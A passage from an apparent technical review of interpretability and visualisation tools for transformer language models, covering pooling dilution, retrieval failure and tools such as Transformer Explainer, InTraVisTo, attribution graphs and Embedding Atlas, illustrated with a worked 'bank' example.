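Other scores in the tool describe a token's nearest neighbours, such as how often they are the same part of speech. Sevastjanova and colleagues exclude other occurrences of the same word because they would fill the list. They found little contextualisation for numbers but a lot for stop words (very common words such as "the") in the upper layers. There, the neighbours of stop words changed from words with a similar function to words that contribute to the sentence's meaning. They define context as a single sentence, so the scores don't measure the effect of a distant paragraph.

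#### Topic drift

If we divide the 1,000-token document into ten chunks and pool each one, then with focused attention every pair of chunks has a cosine similarity above 0.9999, and a similarity matrix would be evenly bright. The matrix would correctly show little drift, since nearly all the text is filler, but it wouldn't show that one word at the start changes the meaning of one at the end. This makes it a poor tool for finding a key instruction or definition.

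#### Retrieval failure

Suppose a query about river banks has a vector pointing along (1, 1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the state of "bank" under focused attention is 0.98 in the river version and 0.20 in the money version. With the pooled vectors of the 10-token texts, the similarities are 0.17 and −0.07. At 1,000 tokens they are 0.0014 and −0.0006, so almost any document with a slight resemblance to the query would rank above both.

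This suggests an order for investigating a failed search. If no token or chunk matches the query, the cause may be the wording, missing context or the model's training. If a chunk matches well but the whole document doesn't, pooling is the likely cause. Moving the passage to the beginning then helps distinguish dilution from position bias, because the passage's share of the text stays the same. The move also changes what the passage can attend to, so moving an unrelated passage of the same length would be a useful comparison.

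#### An early instruction

The cue could stand for an instruction such as "answer in French", and "bank" for the point where the answer begins. In the focused case, changing the instruction moves the state at "bank" by 1.6 and leaves all the filler states unchanged, so a plot has to include the positions where the instruction should matter. Later layers may not use the changed state, so we also need to check whether the answer switches language.

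### Tools that link several views

Several interactive tools let users move between levels, though "linked views" can mean very different things.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Explainer*, describe a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in the browser and draws the computation as a continuous flow from left to right. Clicking on a stage opens its details:

- **Embedding:** each token's number, its embedding row, its position vector and their sum, with the vectors as coloured strips.
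- **Attention:** the matrix of scores before and after masking and softmax, with exact values on hover.
- **Probabilities:** the scores for the next token and how settings such as temperature change them.

Users can type their own text, so they could enter a sentence with "river" and then with "money" and watch the attention weights change. But the tool shows only one layer and one head at a time, and it has no scatter plot or pooled vector. In a study with 90 participants, it improved understanding more than a blog post or a video. That supports using it for teaching, but the study did not test whether people could use it to diagnose a model.

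*InTraVisTo* is closer to a research instrument. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, link a grid of words, one per layer and position, to a diagram of the flow between components. The grid resembles the logit lens, but by default the matrix that turns states into words changes gradually with depth:

W(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) × (input embeddings) + (ℓ/L) × (output matrix)

This suits models with untied embeddings, whose early states are easier to read with the input embedding table. Colours can show the top word's probability, how spread out the distribution is, or the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layer.

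In the flow diagram, wider bands mean larger contributions. The share for attention is

‖attention output‖ / (‖attention output‖ + ‖previous state‖)

For "bank" in the 1,000-token text, this share is 45% with focused attention and 50% with uniform attention, so we can't learn anything about the cue from the share alone. The tool then divides the flow among the earlier positions in proportion to their average attention weights. The cue would get 36% in the focused case and 0.05% in the uniform one. Because the division depends on attention weights, an attention sink can get a wide band even when it adds almost nothing.

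Users can also test a reading by replacing one word's direction in a state with another's:

h(new) = h + (h · e(old)) (e(new) − e(old))

If we replace "river" with "money" in the state (0.8, 1.2, 0), the formula gives

(0.8, 1.2, 0) + 0.8 × (−2, 0, 0) = (−0.8, 1.2, 0)

which is exactly the state from the money version. In a real model, we could then see whether the output changes too.

Brunello and colleagues tried this on an error by Mistral 7B, which reversed 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. The grid showed an "8" in the feed-forward output of the fourth-last layer at the position where the model wrongly produced a "3". Injecting an "8" before the error corrected the swapped digits, but the model then added an extra "3" at the end. The injection shows that the state influences the digit, but not that the feed-forward layer's "8" was lost in the original run. One example is also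 not enough to estimate how common such errors are.

Other tools display features instead of whole states. A feature is a direction that an additional trained network finds, ideally one with a recognisable meaning. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia shows graphs of how features lead to an output, and a card for each feature. The interface in *CLT-Forge* (2026) links such graphs to the tokens and example texts that activate a feature most, and lets users intervene on groups of features. These graphs come from a replacement model with fixed attention weights. For our document, such a graph could show the cue's effect on "bank" through the weight of 0.8, but not why the weight is 0.8 rather than 1/n.

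*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combines attention maps with t-SNE plots for models that process both text and images. It fits a separate t-SNE to each layer, so we can't follow a dot from one layer to the next. It also removes stop words, which can carry a lot of context. *Visualising Information Flow in Large Language Models via Diffusion Tensor Imaging* (Fabian, 2026) argues that point plots of single words disregard context, and instead draws how representations change from token to token within each layer.

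*Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool of the same name, developed at Apple, that can display pooled vectors. It draws a UMAP plot with one dot per text and links the plot to a table and to charts of the texts' metadata. In a demonstration with 196,630 wine reviews, selecting three countries in a chart highlights their reviews on the map, and clicking on a dot opens the review. Users can also search for a text's nearest neighbours. The Python package index lists version 0.20.0 (Apple, *Embedding Atlas*), and Product Hunt records a new launch in March 2026 (*Embedding Atlas*, 2025).

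The tool finds and labels clusters from the density of dots on the two-dimensional map, so it may give a convincing name to a false cluster created by UMAP. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool has no side-by-side view for comparing datasets.

None of these tools displays embedding rows, hidden states and pooled vectors together for one document. Embedding Atlas could come close, because it accepts vectors, plot coordinates and neighbour lists computed elsewhere. For the "bank" document, we could load one record per vector, with columns for version, layer, position and vector type. The coordinates should come from one PCA fitted to both versions, and the neighbour lists from the full vectors. Filtering by position would show only the two "bank" states, and filtering by type would show only the two pooled vectors. On a map of the 1,000-token texts, the pooled dots would lie almost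 on top of each other, so the table should also give the exact distances.
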